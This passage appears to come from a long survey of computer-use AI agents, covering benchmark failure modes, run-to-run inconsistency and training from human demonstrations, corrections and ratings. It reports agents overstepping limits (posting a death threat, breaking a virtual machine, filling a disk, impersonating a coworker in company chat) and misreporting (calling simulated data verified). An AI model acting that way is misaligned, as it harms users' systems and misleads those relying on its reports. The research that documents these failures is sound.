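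GPT-5.6 Sol doesn't fit the pattern. It completed 74.8% of tasks but 93.1% of subgoals, so it typically missed only two or three subgoals in a failed task, while Opus 5 missed about five. Two agents with nearly the same task completion rate can therefore leave very different amounts of work unfinished.

### Early errors and missed repairs

An agent's reliability depends as much on how often it repairs its errors as on how often it makes them. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) traced the errors in 95 failed runs by six multi-agent systems. The tasks were mostly research and programming rather than desktop work. The error that caused the failure typically occurred 18% of the way through a run, often as a bad decision or an invented fact, and went undetected for most of the remaining steps.

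In 68 of the 95 runs, the record contained evidence of the error before the run failed, but agents acted on that evidence in only seven. In one run, an agent whose job was to check the results noted that the distances to some gyms were "simulated" but still reported the gyms as verified.

Wang and colleagues also describe an agent in a simulated company that had to ask a coworker, Alex Turner, where to find some code. The agent was logged into the company chat as an administrator and renamed its own account "Alex Turner". It then sent the question to somebody else. Although the screen had shown both mistakes, the agent spent the remaining 81 turns waiting for an answer.

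Agents responded to problems in 34 runs, usually by retrying or changing the plan, but no response fully removed the error. This is partly because the study included only failed runs, and a run in which an agent repaired its only serious error would probably have succeeded. The study therefore can't show what share of errors agents repair. The labels came from a language model, Claude, and the study didn't measure how much people would agree with them.

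Returning to an earlier state would have been enough in only 35 runs. In another 56, the fault was in the plan, the task description or the rule for stopping, so the agents would have restarted with the same fault.

For every model examined on OSWorld 2.0, recovery and repair together made up less than 7% of the effort. That figure isn't a repair rate, since it would also be low for an agent that made few errors. But most of these attempts ended with only part of the work done, so there was plenty left to correct.

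### Failures that the agent did not cause

Some recorded failures are benchmark scoring errors. In *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, Dong, Ma and colleagues (2026) audited 150 trajectories that OSWorld or one of four web benchmarks had marked as failed. Two language models reviewed every trajectory, and two groups of people independently reviewed 104 of them, including all those on which the models disagreed.

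The checker's verdicts were judged wrong in 15.3% of cases (95% confidence interval, 10.4 to 22.0%). In 16 of these, the checker had rejected a correct result, such as an agent's correct list of five book recommendations. Another seven involved tasks that were impossible or broken, including an OSWorld task that asked for the battery percentage on a virtual machine with no battery. Five other cases had too little evidence to decide.

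Dong and colleagues checked 57 recorded failures on OSWorld and found that ten of the verdicts were wrong. The share could be higher for today's best agents, because better agents have fewer genuine failures but still can't pass an impossible task. The audit didn't cover recorded passes, so it doesn't measure how many of those were wrong.

The harness can also cause failures. The records that Wang and colleagues used included 58 failed runs by one multi-agent system. In 26 of them, the model provider's content filter blocked a request and stopped the system. The harness then produced a final answer in 25 of those runs, although no agent had written one. Human annotators had blamed most of those failures on a particular agent, usually the one that browsed the web.

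### Planning, checking and clicking

That left 122 genuine failures in the audit by Dong and colleagues. They assigned each one to the earliest error that made the attempt unsuccessful:

| What went wrong | Failures | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated an action that had no effect | 36 | 29.5% |
| Kept planning without finding an alternative | 20 | 16.4% |
| Broke a condition in the instructions | 18 | 14.8% |
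| Chose the wrong place or control on the screen | 9 | 7.4% |
| Stopped too early | 8 | 6.6% |
| Used a tool incorrectly or met a limit on its actions | 6 | 4.9% |
| Planned around a feature that did not exist | 5 | 4.1% |
| Checked the result badly or not at all | 4 | 3.3% |
| Lost information from earlier steps | 2 | 1.6% |
| Other or ambiguous | 14 | 11.5% |

Failures of checking and feedback make up 39.3% of the total, planning failures 35.2%, and problems carrying out actions only 13.9%. Most of the checking failures are basic. In one attempt, the agent clicked "ALL RESULTS" 27 times while the screen kept showing "No Results".

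A simple program in the harness could detect repeated actions followed by identical screenshots without calling a model. Dong and colleagues suggest this but haven't tested it. The program would need to allow for pages that load slowly, and the agent would still need to find a better action after the program detected the repetition.

The exact shares are uncertain because the two models agreed only moderately on the cause of a failure, though they agreed on whether it was genuine in 92.7% of cases. When an agent repeats itself, it's often hard to tell whether it has nothing else to try or hasn't detected that its actions are having no effect. But the gap between the shares of these failures and of misplaced clicks is large enough that it would remain even if many failures were relabelled.

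### What goes wrong in longer work

Losing earlier information caused only two failures in the audit, but it is one of the main problems on OSWorld 2.0, where an agent has to remember details over hundreds of steps. In the reimbursement task, Opus 4.7 collected much of the evidence it needed but submitted the claim with incorrect daily allowances and attachments. The OSWorld 2.0 paper attributes such errors to agents keeping what they've learned only in their reasoning or in compressed summaries.

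Agents also miss information that arrives while they are working. In a purchase-order task, a chat message overrides an earlier rule while the agent is handling another request, and a later correction changes the budget and the permitted suppliers. Opus 4.7 kept the workbook in order but missed one person's approval. GPT-5.5 edited the underlying file directly and overwrote a protected row. When information is missing, some agents guess or leave a gap rather than ask. In a visa-related task, weaker attempts submitted incomplete applications without asking the user for the missing financial evidence.

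Agents fail differently on specialist work. In one task, the agent has to turn an engineering drawing of a bracket into a three-dimensional model in FreeCAD, a design program. Agents could read the dimensions and produce a plausible bracket, but they got the geometry wrong. In video editing, they could produce something that looked similar to the target but lost the structure of the timeline.

Some failures happen because the screen changes between the agent's observation and its action. A travel website in the benchmark has a pop-up advertisement that keeps moving. The agent finds the close button in its screenshot, but the button has moved by the time it clicks. More careful reasoning could make this worse if it delays the click.

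A person would hardly notice the pop-up, which helps to explain why the time a task takes a person is an imperfect guide to how hard it is for an agent. Of the tasks that take a person under 30 minutes, only 11.1% were easy for agents and 44.4% were hard, judged by the models' average partial credit. Of those that take more than two hours, 76.3% were hard. Length clearly matters, but assuming a constant risk of failure per minute of human time leaves out much of what makes a task hard for agents.

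Finally, agents submit work without checking what matters. In the reimbursement task, an agent read the rules for account codes and compared the receipts with the bank charges, but the report it submitted could still contain wrong fields or lack documents. In the purchase-order task, agents often failed to revise an early decision properly even after seeing evidence against it.

### Pressing on when the task makes no sense

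An agent may carry out every step correctly on a task it should have questioned or refused. Shayegani, Hines and colleagues (2026), in *Just Do It!?*, call this blind goal-directedness, the tendency to pursue a goal whether or not it is feasible, safe or sensible in context. They built BLIND-ACT, a benchmark of 90 tasks on OSWorld's virtual machines, to measure it in nine models.

A judge model decided whether the agent showed an intention to press on with an undesirable action, and whether it carried the action out in full. The judge agreed with human annotators 93.75% of the time. The benchmark has 30 tasks of each kind:

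| Problem with the task | Example | Intended | Carried out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful in context | Post the text of a file, which turns out to contain a death threat | 81.1% | 52.5% |
| Ambiguous | Run "the script" that tidies a folder, when there are two and one deletes everything | 74.0% | 42.6% |
| Contradictory or impossible | Protect confidential files by giving every user full access | 87.4% | 28.9% |

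Over all 90 tasks, the models showed the intention 80.8% of the time and carried it out 41.3% of the time. Contradictory and impossible tasks have the lowest completion rate, largely because nearly half of them can't be completed, but attempting them can still do harm. When asked to create a 20,000-gigabyte partition on a much smaller disk, some agents failed in the graphical interface, turned to terminal commands and left the virtual machine unable to start.

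Claude Opus 4 intended the smallest share of the undesirable actions, 63.3%, and DeepSeek-R1 the largest, 95.5%. The small model Qwen2.5-7B intended 84.4% but carried out 21.1%. It did less damage mainly because it was bad at using a computer, so making such a model more capable could make it more dangerous.

Telling the agents to consider safety, feasibility and context reduced the average rate of intention to 65.2%, and telling them to pause and reflect before each action reduced it to 61.4%. Some agents recognised the problem while reasoning but went ahead anyway. Others treated the user's request as enough to justify an action.

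These rates don't show how often agents behave this way in ordinary use. Shayegani and colleagues refined the tasks until they reliably produced the behaviour, and all nine models date from 2025 or earlier. But similar behaviour appeared in newer models on OSWorld 2.0, whose tasks are ordinary work. One agent found only about 398 megabytes of free disk space and still downloaded 372 megabytes of audio, which filled the disk. Another repeatedly shut down LibreOffice by force and ignored warnings about recovering documents. (A later section deals with harm to outside systems.)

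### What newer models have improved

The clearest progress is in operating the interface. In 2024, the best model in the original *OSWorld* study completed 12.24% of the tasks, and it struggled mainly to find the right place on the screen and to use the software. On OSWorld-Pro, 92.5% of Claude Opus 4.8's clicks now make progress towards a subgoal, up from 86.3% for its predecessor, Opus 4.7. The share for drags and other pointer movements rose more, from 41.0% to 74.3%.

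MiniMax M3 still lags behind other recent models. Only 39.0% of its clicks make progress, and in one attempt it repeatedly missed the button that closes a window.

Some newer models also give up sooner on tasks that can't be done. Opus 4.7 spent an average of 32.2 steps on each infeasible subgoal it attempted, Opus 4.8 spent 12.1 and Opus 5 spent 9.5, but Claude Sonnet 5 spent 39.8. Giving up sooner saves time and limits the damage, but a model that does so may still have failed to recognise at the start that the request made no sense.

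Opus 5 still wastes steps on feasible tasks. In one OSWorld-Pro attempt, it took 59 consecutive irrelevant actions that didn't advance the subgoal. Dong's team found that it sometimes did this for more than 50 steps even in attempts where it eventually completed the whole task.

There is less evidence about memory, missed messages and checking in long workflows. The detailed analysis of failures on OSWorld 2.0 covers models only up to June 2026. Scores have risen since, so some of these failures have probably become rarer, but the scores don't show which.

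## Why the same agent passes once and fails the next time

Many errors that ruin one attempt at a task don't recur in the next. Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents*, measured this on OSWorld with Agent S3 running on GPT-5. In ten attempts per task, the agent solved about 78% of the tasks at least once but only about 36% every time. About 42% of the tasks were therefore mixed, meaning the agent solved them in some attempts and failed in others. It never solved the remaining 22%.

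The experiments tested three possible causes: randomness in the model and on the screen, ambiguous instructions, and plans that change from one attempt to the next. Each experiment ran every task three times under changed conditions and compared the results with three runs under the original conditions.

### Counting the tasks gained and lost

Because an overall score can hide changes on individual tasks, Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues compared the settings task by task. They called a task reliably solved if the agent passed all three runs. Let *b* be the number of tasks that became reliable under the new setting and *c* the number that stopped being reliable. If the new setting made no difference, each of these tasks would be equally likely to have moved in either direction, like a coin toss. McNemar's test calculates

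(*b* − *c*)² / (*b* + *c*),

and luck alone produces a value above 3.84 less than 5% of the time. With 30 tasks gained and 10 lost, the value is 10, which is strong evidence of an improvement. With 105 gained and 85 lost, the net gain is also 20, but the value is only 2.1.

The test is useful because, with only three runs, chance alone can make many tasks look reliable in one set of runs and unreliable in the next. The researchers also used the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which detects smaller changes, such as a task going from one success in three runs to two.

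The 24 comparisons used two tests each, so around two results would look significant even if none of the changes had any effect. Many of the comparisons also share the same baseline runs. If a model happened to do badly in those, every change would look like an improvement.

### Randomness in the model

Even at a temperature of zero, which should make outputs repeatable, the same input often produces different outputs. Computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of the additions can change the total. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* gives the example that (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ comes out as 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) comes out as 0.1. The order depends on how busy the server is. A server processes several users' requests together in a batch, and LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) explains that the size of the batch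 changes how the processor splits up long sums.

The resulting differences are tiny. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) found that they hardly affect tokens whose probability is close to 0 or 1, but matter for those between 0.2 and 0.8, where the model has more than one plausible continuation. One different token can change the whole attempt, because the model conditions everything that follows on it.

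Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, compared two runs of the model Qwen3-32B on a programming task, both at a temperature of zero. The model produced the same 93 tokens of reasoning in each run, then continued with "Let me search" in the first and "Let me check" in the second. In the first run it searched a single file and put its change in the wrong place. In the second it searched a whole directory and solved the task.

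In 60,000 attempts by three models at programming tasks, with ten runs of each setting, scores varied about as much between runs at a temperature of zero as at ordinary temperatures. For one model, DeepSWE-preview, temperature zero only delayed the first difference between a typical pair of runs from the 5th token to the 56th. It also reduced that model's success rate from 31.4% to 20.4%, while another model, Devstral 2, did equally well either way.

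In 2025, Thinking Machines Lab published routines that remove the rounding differences by adding numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, but these routines are slow. In a test reported in *LLM-42* (2026), a single request that needed them cut the output of the whole batch by 56%.

Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues combined such routines with a temperature of zero, which should make a model give the same output for the same input. GPT-5 requires a temperature of 1, so they used three smaller models. In another setting, the model also wrote a plan from the instruction and the first screenshot, and the agent followed that plan in every run. The table gives average success followed by pass^3, the share of tasks passed in all three runs.

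| Model | Ordinary sampling | Temperature zero | Temperature zero and a fixed plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 32.9% / 22.2% | 29.3% / 16.6% | 31.3% / 21.9% |
| OpenCUA | 22.6% / 12.5% | 25.9% / 18.0% | 26.2% / 18.8% |
| UI-TARS-1.5 | 25.3% / 15.2% | 29.0% / 20.5% | 26.4% / 16.9% |

At temperature zero, OpenCUA had a net gain of 20 reliable tasks and UI-TARS a net gain of 19, while Qwen had a net loss of 20. The gap between average success and pass^3 changed much less, narrowing from 10.1 points to 7.9 for OpenCUA and to 8.5 for UI-TARS, and widening from 10.7 to 12.7 for Qwen. So most of the inconsistency remained after sampling randomness was removed. If identical inputs produce identical outputs, that inconsistency must come from differences in what the agent sees on the screen.

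The fixed plan repaired most of the damage to Qwen, made little difference to OpenCUA and cancelled much of UI-TARS's gain. (The paper reports a net gain of 14 tasks for UI-TARS with a fixed plan, but its pass^3 scores imply only about six.)

### Randomness on the screen

Two runs rarely start from the same screen. In *GUI-HARVEST*, Yang, Qu and colleagues (2026) reset a virtual machine to the same saved state twice, a minute apart, and the first screenshots differed. The clock, notifications and web content can change, and a slow page or an unexpected dialog can alter the effect of the same click. In one of their examples, two runs took the same first four steps, diverged at the fifth and received opposite scores.

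Hydari and Iqbal (2026) point out in *The Token Not Taken* that fixing the seed, the number that makes a model's random draws repeatable, does not keep a web page or a database from changing. According to Epoch AI, about 10% of OSWorld tasks rely on live data from the internet. Crashed virtual machines and exhausted accounts can also turn a pass into a failure, so Sediqin and colleagues excluded such runs before judging how consistent an agent was.

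Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues changed the desktop's wallpaper, cursor size, dock position, icons and time zone to see how much small differences matter. Claude Sonnet 4.6's pass^3 fell from 61.2% to 55.7%, a net loss of 20 tasks. GPT-5 had a net loss of ten tasks, which could be chance, and Kimi K2.5's score hardly changed.

Claude's average success fell from 70.2% to 67.5% under the changed conditions. The effect may be larger than that, because one of the three runs averaged for those conditions was the first baseline run. If that run was typical of the baseline, the two runs on altered desktops averaged about 66%.

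The time zone change might not be cosmetic, although the researchers describe all these changes that way. They moved the clock from Los Angeles to Tokyo or London, and for much of the day the date in Tokyo is one day later than in Los Angeles. The date affects the right answer to some OSWorld tasks, such as finding a hotel for "next weekend".

### Ambiguous instructions

In one OSWorld task, the agent has to add a note to a slide. Kimi added a comment, but the checker looked for speaker notes, the text below the slide that only the presenter sees. Either reading of "note" is reasonable, and an agent that chose differently from run to run would pass some runs and fail others.

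To remove such ambiguity, the researchers had GPT-5 read each task's checker and rewrite the instruction to mention anything the checker required. In a separate experiment, they kept the original instructions and allowed the agent up to five retries after a failure. Some agents learned only that they had failed. Others received feedback from a simulated user, a language model that knew what the checker expected. Pass^3 rose in every case:

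| Model | Original | Clarified instructions | Retries, told only of failure | Retries with feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 45.4% | 57.6% | 55.7% | 63.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 61.2% | 67.3% | 66.8% | 70.6% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 35.7% | 38.2% | 49.6% | 63.4% |

With clarified instructions, GPT-5 had a net gain of 48 reliable tasks and Claude had a net gain of 22. GPT-5's published scores imply a gain of 44 rather than 48, so its original score may be about a point too high. Kimi's net gain of nine could be due to chance. For GPT-5 and Claude, one attempt with a clear instruction was slightly more reliable than up to six attempts with an unclear one.

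Clarification improved average success almost as much as it improved reliability. GPT-5's average rose by 10.5 points and its pass^3 by 12.2, so the gap between them narrowed only from 12.2 points to 10.5. Claude's gap narrowed from 9.0 to 5.8, while Kimi's widened from 15.1 to 17.3. Much of the benefit probably came from tasks that the agent had previously failed every time. For example, success at adding Yann LeCun's details to a spreadsheet rose from 0% to 100%. The experiment is therefore good evidence that unclear instructions cause failures, but weaker evidence that they cause an agent to pass once and fail the next time.

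The retries also seem to have helped less than fresh attempts would have. GPT-5 averaged 64.5% when told only that it had failed. In a separate experiment, it solved 57.6% of tasks with one attempt and about 78% with ten. Since each extra attempt adds less than the one before, six fresh attempts should solve at least 69%, assuming the two experiments used similar settings. In the published examples, a retry continues from whatever the failed attempt left behind, which may explain the difference.

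### Is the ambiguity real?

GPT-5 wrote the clarifications from the checker's code, so they could raise the success rate even when the instruction was clear and the checker was wrong. In one task, the user wants the addresses of five self-service machines for visa applications, but the checker accepts exactly three. The clarified instruction asks for three addresses, and with it the agent went from passing none of three runs to passing all three.

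In another task, the user asked Claude to turn off "Dim screen when inactive". Claude turned off dimming, but the checker tested a different setting, which controls how long the computer waits before it counts as inactive. The simulated user then gave Claude the exact name and value of that setting. The researchers treat the instruction as ambiguous, but it seems fairer to call the checker faulty.

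A checker that rejects valid solutions can make an agent look inconsistent when it isn't. If the agent solves a task in two equally good ways on different days and the checker accepts only one, the agent gets one pass and one failure. Epoch AI found serious errors in about 10% of OSWorld tasks, or roughly 36. That is not far below GPT-5's net gain of 48, though the two groups of tasks may not overlap much. One checker requires a car rental to start and end at noon, although the instruction mentions only the dates. Of the ten wrong verdicts that Dong and colleagues found on OSWorld, eight were rejections of valid solutions.

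Other instructions are unclear. "Make Times New Roman the default Font" could apply to the open document or to every future one. Epoch AI's two reviewers disagreed about whether "align the first textbox" was too ambiguous to be a fair task. They noted that people solved 72% of the original tasks, which suggests that ambiguity affects at most 28%.

The rewriting introduced new errors. The researchers corrected 25 of the 361 new instructions by hand, 20 because they made the task impossible and five because they made it too easy. One instruction was to darken an image that the user wanted brighter, because GPT-5 had misinterpreted the name of a function in the checker. Another included the address of the web page that the agent was supposed to find.

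The researchers found these errors by looking for large changes in the results of GPT-5 and Claude, so smaller giveaways may remain. The new instruction for the LeCun task, for example, includes the address of his Google Scholar profile and specifies which publication to use. GPT-5, which wrote the clarifications, gained the most from them, and Kimi, which the researchers did not use to check them, gained the least. This may be a coincidence, or the new wording may have suited some models better than others.

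The simulated user had an even greater advantage. It knew that the attempt had failed and often what the checker wanted, down to the name of a configuration file. Few real users could provide that, so GPT-5's 63.2% is closer to an upper limit for this kind of help than to a forecast. (A later section deals with help from real people.)

### Plans that change from run to run

An agent may also fail because it chooses a good plan in one run and a fragile one in the next. To test this, Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues started from the clarified instructions and had a model compare the successful and failed runs of each task. It wrote a list of things to do, a list of things to avoid and a step-by-step plan, which the agent received in its next three runs. They then repeated the process to refine the advice. Pass^3 changed as follows:

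| Model | No advice | After one round | After two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 57.6% | 61.8% | 65.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 67.3% | 63.2% | 66.2% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 38.2% | 43.5% | 42.4% |

Over the two rounds, GPT-5's average success rose by 4.4 points and its pass^3 by 7.5. Kimi's average rose by 0.8 points and its pass^3 by 4.2. Unlike with the clarified instructions, most of the improvement was in consistency, which supports the idea that agents are inconsistent partly because their plans change from one run to the next.

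Claude had a net loss of 15 reliable tasks after one round, and luck or a change in the environment seems a more likely cause than incomplete advice. The researchers suggest that Claude often works through code, whose effects don't appear in screenshots, so the model that wrote the advice missed important details. But a task can count as lost only if Claude had passed all three of its original runs, and the researchers gave no advice for those tasks. At least 15 tasks were therefore lost without any advice, assuming that the original score and the advice came from the same runs, as the paper implies.

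Claude's average fell by 1.8 points after the first round, but three runs are too few to confirm differences that small. Bjarnason and colleagues calculated that, on their programming benchmark, detecting a 2-point improvement in average success would take about nine runs of each agent, and detecting a 1-point improvement would take 36.

The advice also came from the same tasks that the agent then repeated, and the model that wrote it had access to which runs had passed. Yang and colleagues tested whether such lessons carry over to other tasks. They too compared repeated runs of the same task, but used the results to change the harness's code. The average scores of six models rose by 1.5 to 10.2 points on 201 tasks held out of this process. With Qwen3-VL-32B, a harness developed from three runs per task scored 50.9% on the full benchmark, compared with 43.1% for one developed from single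 runs.

### Newer models and fixed procedures

Before improving the harness, Yang and colleagues also measured how often results changed between runs. Across three runs, 11.8% to 20.4% of OSWorld tasks received both a zero and a positive score, depending on the model. The share was 12.4% for GPT-5 with Agent S3, lower than in the April study, where it must have been at least 18% to produce the published scores. The two studies are not quite comparable, because Yang and colleagues stopped each attempt after 15 steps and counted partial scores as positive.

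More recent models are still inconsistent. *Neuro-Symbolic Computer Use* (Suh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) is a September study that shares several researchers with the April one. It tested GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Opus 5 on OSWorld. Terra's average success was 55.9%, but its pass^3 was only 34.6%. Opus 5 did much better, with an average of 74.1% and a pass^3 of 68.4%.

They then turned the agent's work into a program for each task. Each program sets the order of the steps in code and calls a model only for decisions that depend on the screen, such as finding a button or checking whether a dialog is open. Judges watched the program run, and another model repaired it when they reported a failure. With these programs, the drop from average success to pass^3 almost disappeared. Terra averaged 53.6% with a pass^3 of 50.4%, and Opus 5 averaged 72.9% with a pass^3 of 72.0%.

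A written plan had helped the smaller models far less in the April study, perhaps because the agent still had to decide every action itself. But a fixed program can also fail consistently. Without the repairs, the programs based on Opus 5 averaged 46.7% with a pass^3 of 45.2%.

Unlike a script that replays recorded clicks, these programs can also cope with some changes. Suh and colleagues developed a set of them with Terra on altered versions of OSWorld tasks, then ran them on the originals. The programs' pass^3 was 55.0% when the altered versions had changed details in the request, such as a date or file name, and 60.0% when they had changed the starting state.

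The method works less well on long tasks. On OSWorld 2.0, the ordinary agent fully completed 28.0% of tasks on average and 22.4% in all three runs. The programs were more consistent, completing 17.5% on average and 16.8% in all three runs, but they completed fewer tasks than the agent on both measures. They averaged 970 lines, and mistakes occurred where the code had to recalculate values that the agent had read from the screen.

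## Training on human demonstrations, corrections and ratings

Fixed programs can make an agent more consistent without changing the language model inside it. Training adjusts the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine how likely it is to output each action. People can contribute demonstrations (recordings of a person doing a task), corrections to particular actions of the agent, and ratings of its attempts.

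In the formula for long tasks, (1 − *e*(1 − *r*))^*n*, *e* is the chance of an error at each of *n* steps and *r* is the share of errors that the agent repairs. Demonstrations mostly show the right action when everything is going well, so they should lower *e*. Corrections also show how to recover from errors, which should raise *r*. Ratings could improve both, but a rating of a whole attempt doesn't show which of its actions were good.

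### Imitation and its weakness

To train on a demonstration, a developer cuts the recording into steps. Each step becomes an example in which the input is the instruction, the screen and the earlier actions, and the right answer is the person's next action. Training changes the parameters to reduce the log loss,

−log *p*,

where *p* is the probability that the model gave to the person's action. The loss is 0.69 when *p* is 50% and 0.11 when it is 90%. Researchers call this imitation learning, behaviour cloning or supervised fine-tuning.

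The weakness of training on demonstrations is that they include only screens the demonstrator reached. Somebody who always clicks the right spreadsheet cell never shows how to undo a heading typed in the wrong one. When the agent makes that mistake, it faces a screen unlike anything in its training, so it is more likely to make another mistake and reach an even less familiar screen.

*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) starts from a bound that Ross and Bagnell had proved earlier. If an agent errs with probability ε per step on the screens a demonstrator reaches, its expected number of mistakes over *T* steps is at most *T*²ε. In the worst case, an agent that makes one mistake goes on to err at every remaining step, so a first mistake at step one leads to *T* mistakes in total, one at step two leads to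 *T* − 1, and so on. If every step is equally risky, the expected total is at most ε(*T* + (*T* − 1) + … + 1), or about half of *T*²ε.

With an error rate of 0.1% per step, an agent that never recovers from a mistake makes 0.46 mistakes on average in 30 steps and about 46 in 318 steps, or roughly a hundred times as many mistakes in a task about ten times as long. If the errors were independent, the averages would be 0.03 and 0.32.

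Like persisting in an error, these extra mistakes lower the success rate only if they prevent repairs. They lower partial credit more, because a lost agent misses all the later checkpoints.

Foster, Block and Misra (2024) showed in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* that imitation can work better than the bound suggests. They analysed training with the log loss for a model that uses the same parameters at every step, as language models do. They proved that, for a given number of demonstrations by an expert who always acts the same way in the same situation, the shortfall grows at most in proportion to the length of the task. If the grade is all-or-nothing, their bound doesn't grow with length. Without further assumptions, having the expert correct the agent's own attempts can't improve on this guarantee.

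The two results are compatible because Ross and Bagnell take the error rate per step as given, while Foster and colleagues take the number of demonstrations as given, and in their analysis the model also learns more from a longer demonstration. Foster and colleagues' proof assumes that the model could in principle copy the expert perfectly, which is doubtful for office work. A person filing an expense claim may rely on something a colleague said that morning, and a model can't learn to reproduce such decisions from screenshots. Foster and colleagues expect corrections to help in practice, for reasons that the theory doesn't yet capture well.

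### Correcting the agent's own mistakes

DAgger, short for dataset aggregation, is the method that Ross and colleagues proposed to deal with unfamiliar states. It works like this:

1. An expert does some tasks, and the developer trains a first version of the agent on the recordings.
2. The agent attempts tasks itself. In the early rounds, the expert may take some of the actions so that the agent doesn't get hopelessly lost.
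3. For every state that the agent reached, the expert gives the action they would have taken there.
4. The developer adds these labels to all the earlier examples and trains a new version on the whole collection.
5. The developer repeats steps 2 to 4 and keeps the version that does best on validation data.

If the agent types "Quantity" in the wrong cell, the expert labels the next screen "undo". A clean demonstration would never include that example. As the agent improves, it reaches different screens, and the expert labels those too.

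With enough rounds, the agent's total loss exceeds the expert's by at most about *uT*ε, where ε is now the error rate on the states the agent itself reaches. The factor *u* is the most that one wrong action can add to the loss if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. For a heading in the wrong cell, *u* is about one step. If the agent sends the wrong claim to the accounts department, the expert may not be able to correct the mistake, so *u* can be as large as *T*, and the bound is then no better than the one for imitation.

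As early as 2022, the startup Adept suggested that human feedback would fix the mistakes of ACT-1, its model for operating web pages.

Some of the clearest recent experiments use a stronger language model as the expert, because a model can label every step cheaply. Lauffer, Deng and colleagues let a weaker model start fixing software bugs and handed each one over to a stronger model after a random number of turns, up to 30 (*Imitation Learning for Multi-turn LM Agents via On-policy Expert Corrections*, 2025). They kept the attempts whose final code passed all the tests and trained the weaker model only on the stronger model's turns. In one attempt, the weaker model spent 29 turns looking for the bug without success, and the stronger model then found it, wrote a fix and tested it.

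On SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software problems, this method outperformed imitating complete expert attempts by 14% in relative terms for a model with 7 billion parameters and by 13% for one with 32 billion. The larger model solved 40.0% of the problems. An existing model trained on complete expert attempts solved 36.4% in the same group's tests, but its developers had reported 40.2%, which would leave the new model with no advantage.

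Li, Qiang and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents*, stayed closer to the original method. At each turn, either the student or a stronger teacher acted, chosen at random, with the teacher acting less often as training progressed. The teacher supplied a label at every turn, even when the student had acted. The 4-billion-parameter student solved 27.3% of SWE-bench Verified, 3.9 percentage points more than with the best alternative method, and the 8-billion-parameter student solved 29.8%, a gain of 3.6 points. On 100 tasks held out from the training collection, the gains were only one and three tasks, respectively.

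Similar methods now exist for graphical interfaces. In the *Xiaomi-GUI-0 Technical Report* (2026), a teacher scores each of the student's actions and takes over after an error. The record of the error and the recovery becomes training data. As the student stops making easy errors, the new data contain more of the harder ones.

*Skill-Guided Continuation Distillation for GUI Agents* (2026) describes a way to train an agent from states where it has gone off course. A version of the agent with extra guidance continues from those states, and its successful attempts become training examples. The guidance is necessary because an agent rarely finds the right action from such a state by itself, so rewarding success alone would teach it little.

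Human corrections of live agents are harder to collect. In *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents*, Guo, Arangarajan and colleagues (2026) gathered 400 browsing sessions with more than 4,200 actions by people and agents. They trained models on these sessions to predict when a user would step in, rather than to learn the action the user then took. The programming results support correction as a method, but the gains may differ when the expert is a person who labels fewer steps and is less consistent.

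### Turning ratings into a reward model

People can often tell which of two attempts is better even when they couldn't easily do the task themselves. To learn from such choices, researchers train a reward model, which gives each attempt a numerical score. If attempts A and B have scores *r*_A and *r*_B, the predicted probability that a person prefers A is

1 / (1 + exp(−(*r*_A − *r*_B))).

If the reward model scores attempt A at 2 and attempt B at 1, it predicts a 73% chance that the person will choose A. The log loss is 0.31 if the person chooses A and 1.31 if they choose B, and training changes the scores more in the second case. After thousands of comparisons, the reward model can score attempts that nobody has rated.

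Only the difference between the scores matters, so adding 10 to both would change nothing. The reward model therefore learns which attempt people would prefer, but not whether either attempt completed the task. If two expense claims both contain a wrong amount, the rater may still pick the neater one, and training will raise its score.

Developers can use the scores for reinforcement learning, in which the model makes many attempts and training makes the actions in high-scoring attempts more likely. They usually add a penalty for moving too far from the starting model, because the model could otherwise learn to exploit the reward model's errors. Alternatively, they can use best-of-N, which samples several attempts and keeps the highest-scoring one without changing the model.

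### WebGPT

Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) combined demonstrations, ratings and selection in *WebGPT*, an early and unusually complete test. They trained versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 to answer open-ended questions using a text-only web browser. At each step, the model received a summary of the question, the current page and its past actions, then output a command, such as to search, click a link or save a quotation. After at most 100 actions, it wrote an answer from the passages it had saved. Most of the questions came from "Explain Like I'm Five", a forum on Reddit.

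The researchers needed demonstrations first, because GPT-3 didn't know the browser's commands. Contractors produced 6,209 demonstrations by answering questions in a graphical version of the browser. People also made 21,548 comparisons between pairs of answers, and the researchers used about 16,000 of these to train the reward model. They then tried reinforcement learning and best-of-64 selection, separately and together.

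The table gives the results for the largest model, which had 175 billion parameters. A figure of 50% would mean no difference.

| Comparison | How often people preferred the first |
|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning against imitation alone | 58% |
| Best of 64 answers against a single answer, both from the imitation model | 68% |
| Best of 64 against the human demonstrators | 56% |
| Best of 64 against the top answer on Reddit | 69% |

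Reinforcement learning raised the score by about 0.32 points and selection raised it by about 0.75, as estimated with the preference formula. Doubling the number of demonstrations added about 0.13 points. If that trend had continued, matching the gain from selection would have taken more than 50 times as many demonstrations.

Selection had some advantages over reinforcement learning in this setting. With 64 attempts, the model could visit many more websites, and the reward model could then score what each attempt had found. The reward model was also trained mostly on answers produced by imitation and selection, so it may have been less reliable on answers produced by reinforcement learning.

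Using reinforcement learning and selection together was hardly better than using selection alone. Nakano and colleagues point out that both methods relied on the same reward model, and that reinforcement learning makes a model's attempts less varied. If training makes an agent take the same approach every time, a judge has less to choose from, so combining feedback and selection will gain less than the sum of their separate gains.

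The comparison with the demonstrators suggests that ratings can make a model better than the people it imitates. Imitation alone would probably not exceed 50% in that comparison, although it might do so slightly by averaging out individual people's mistakes.

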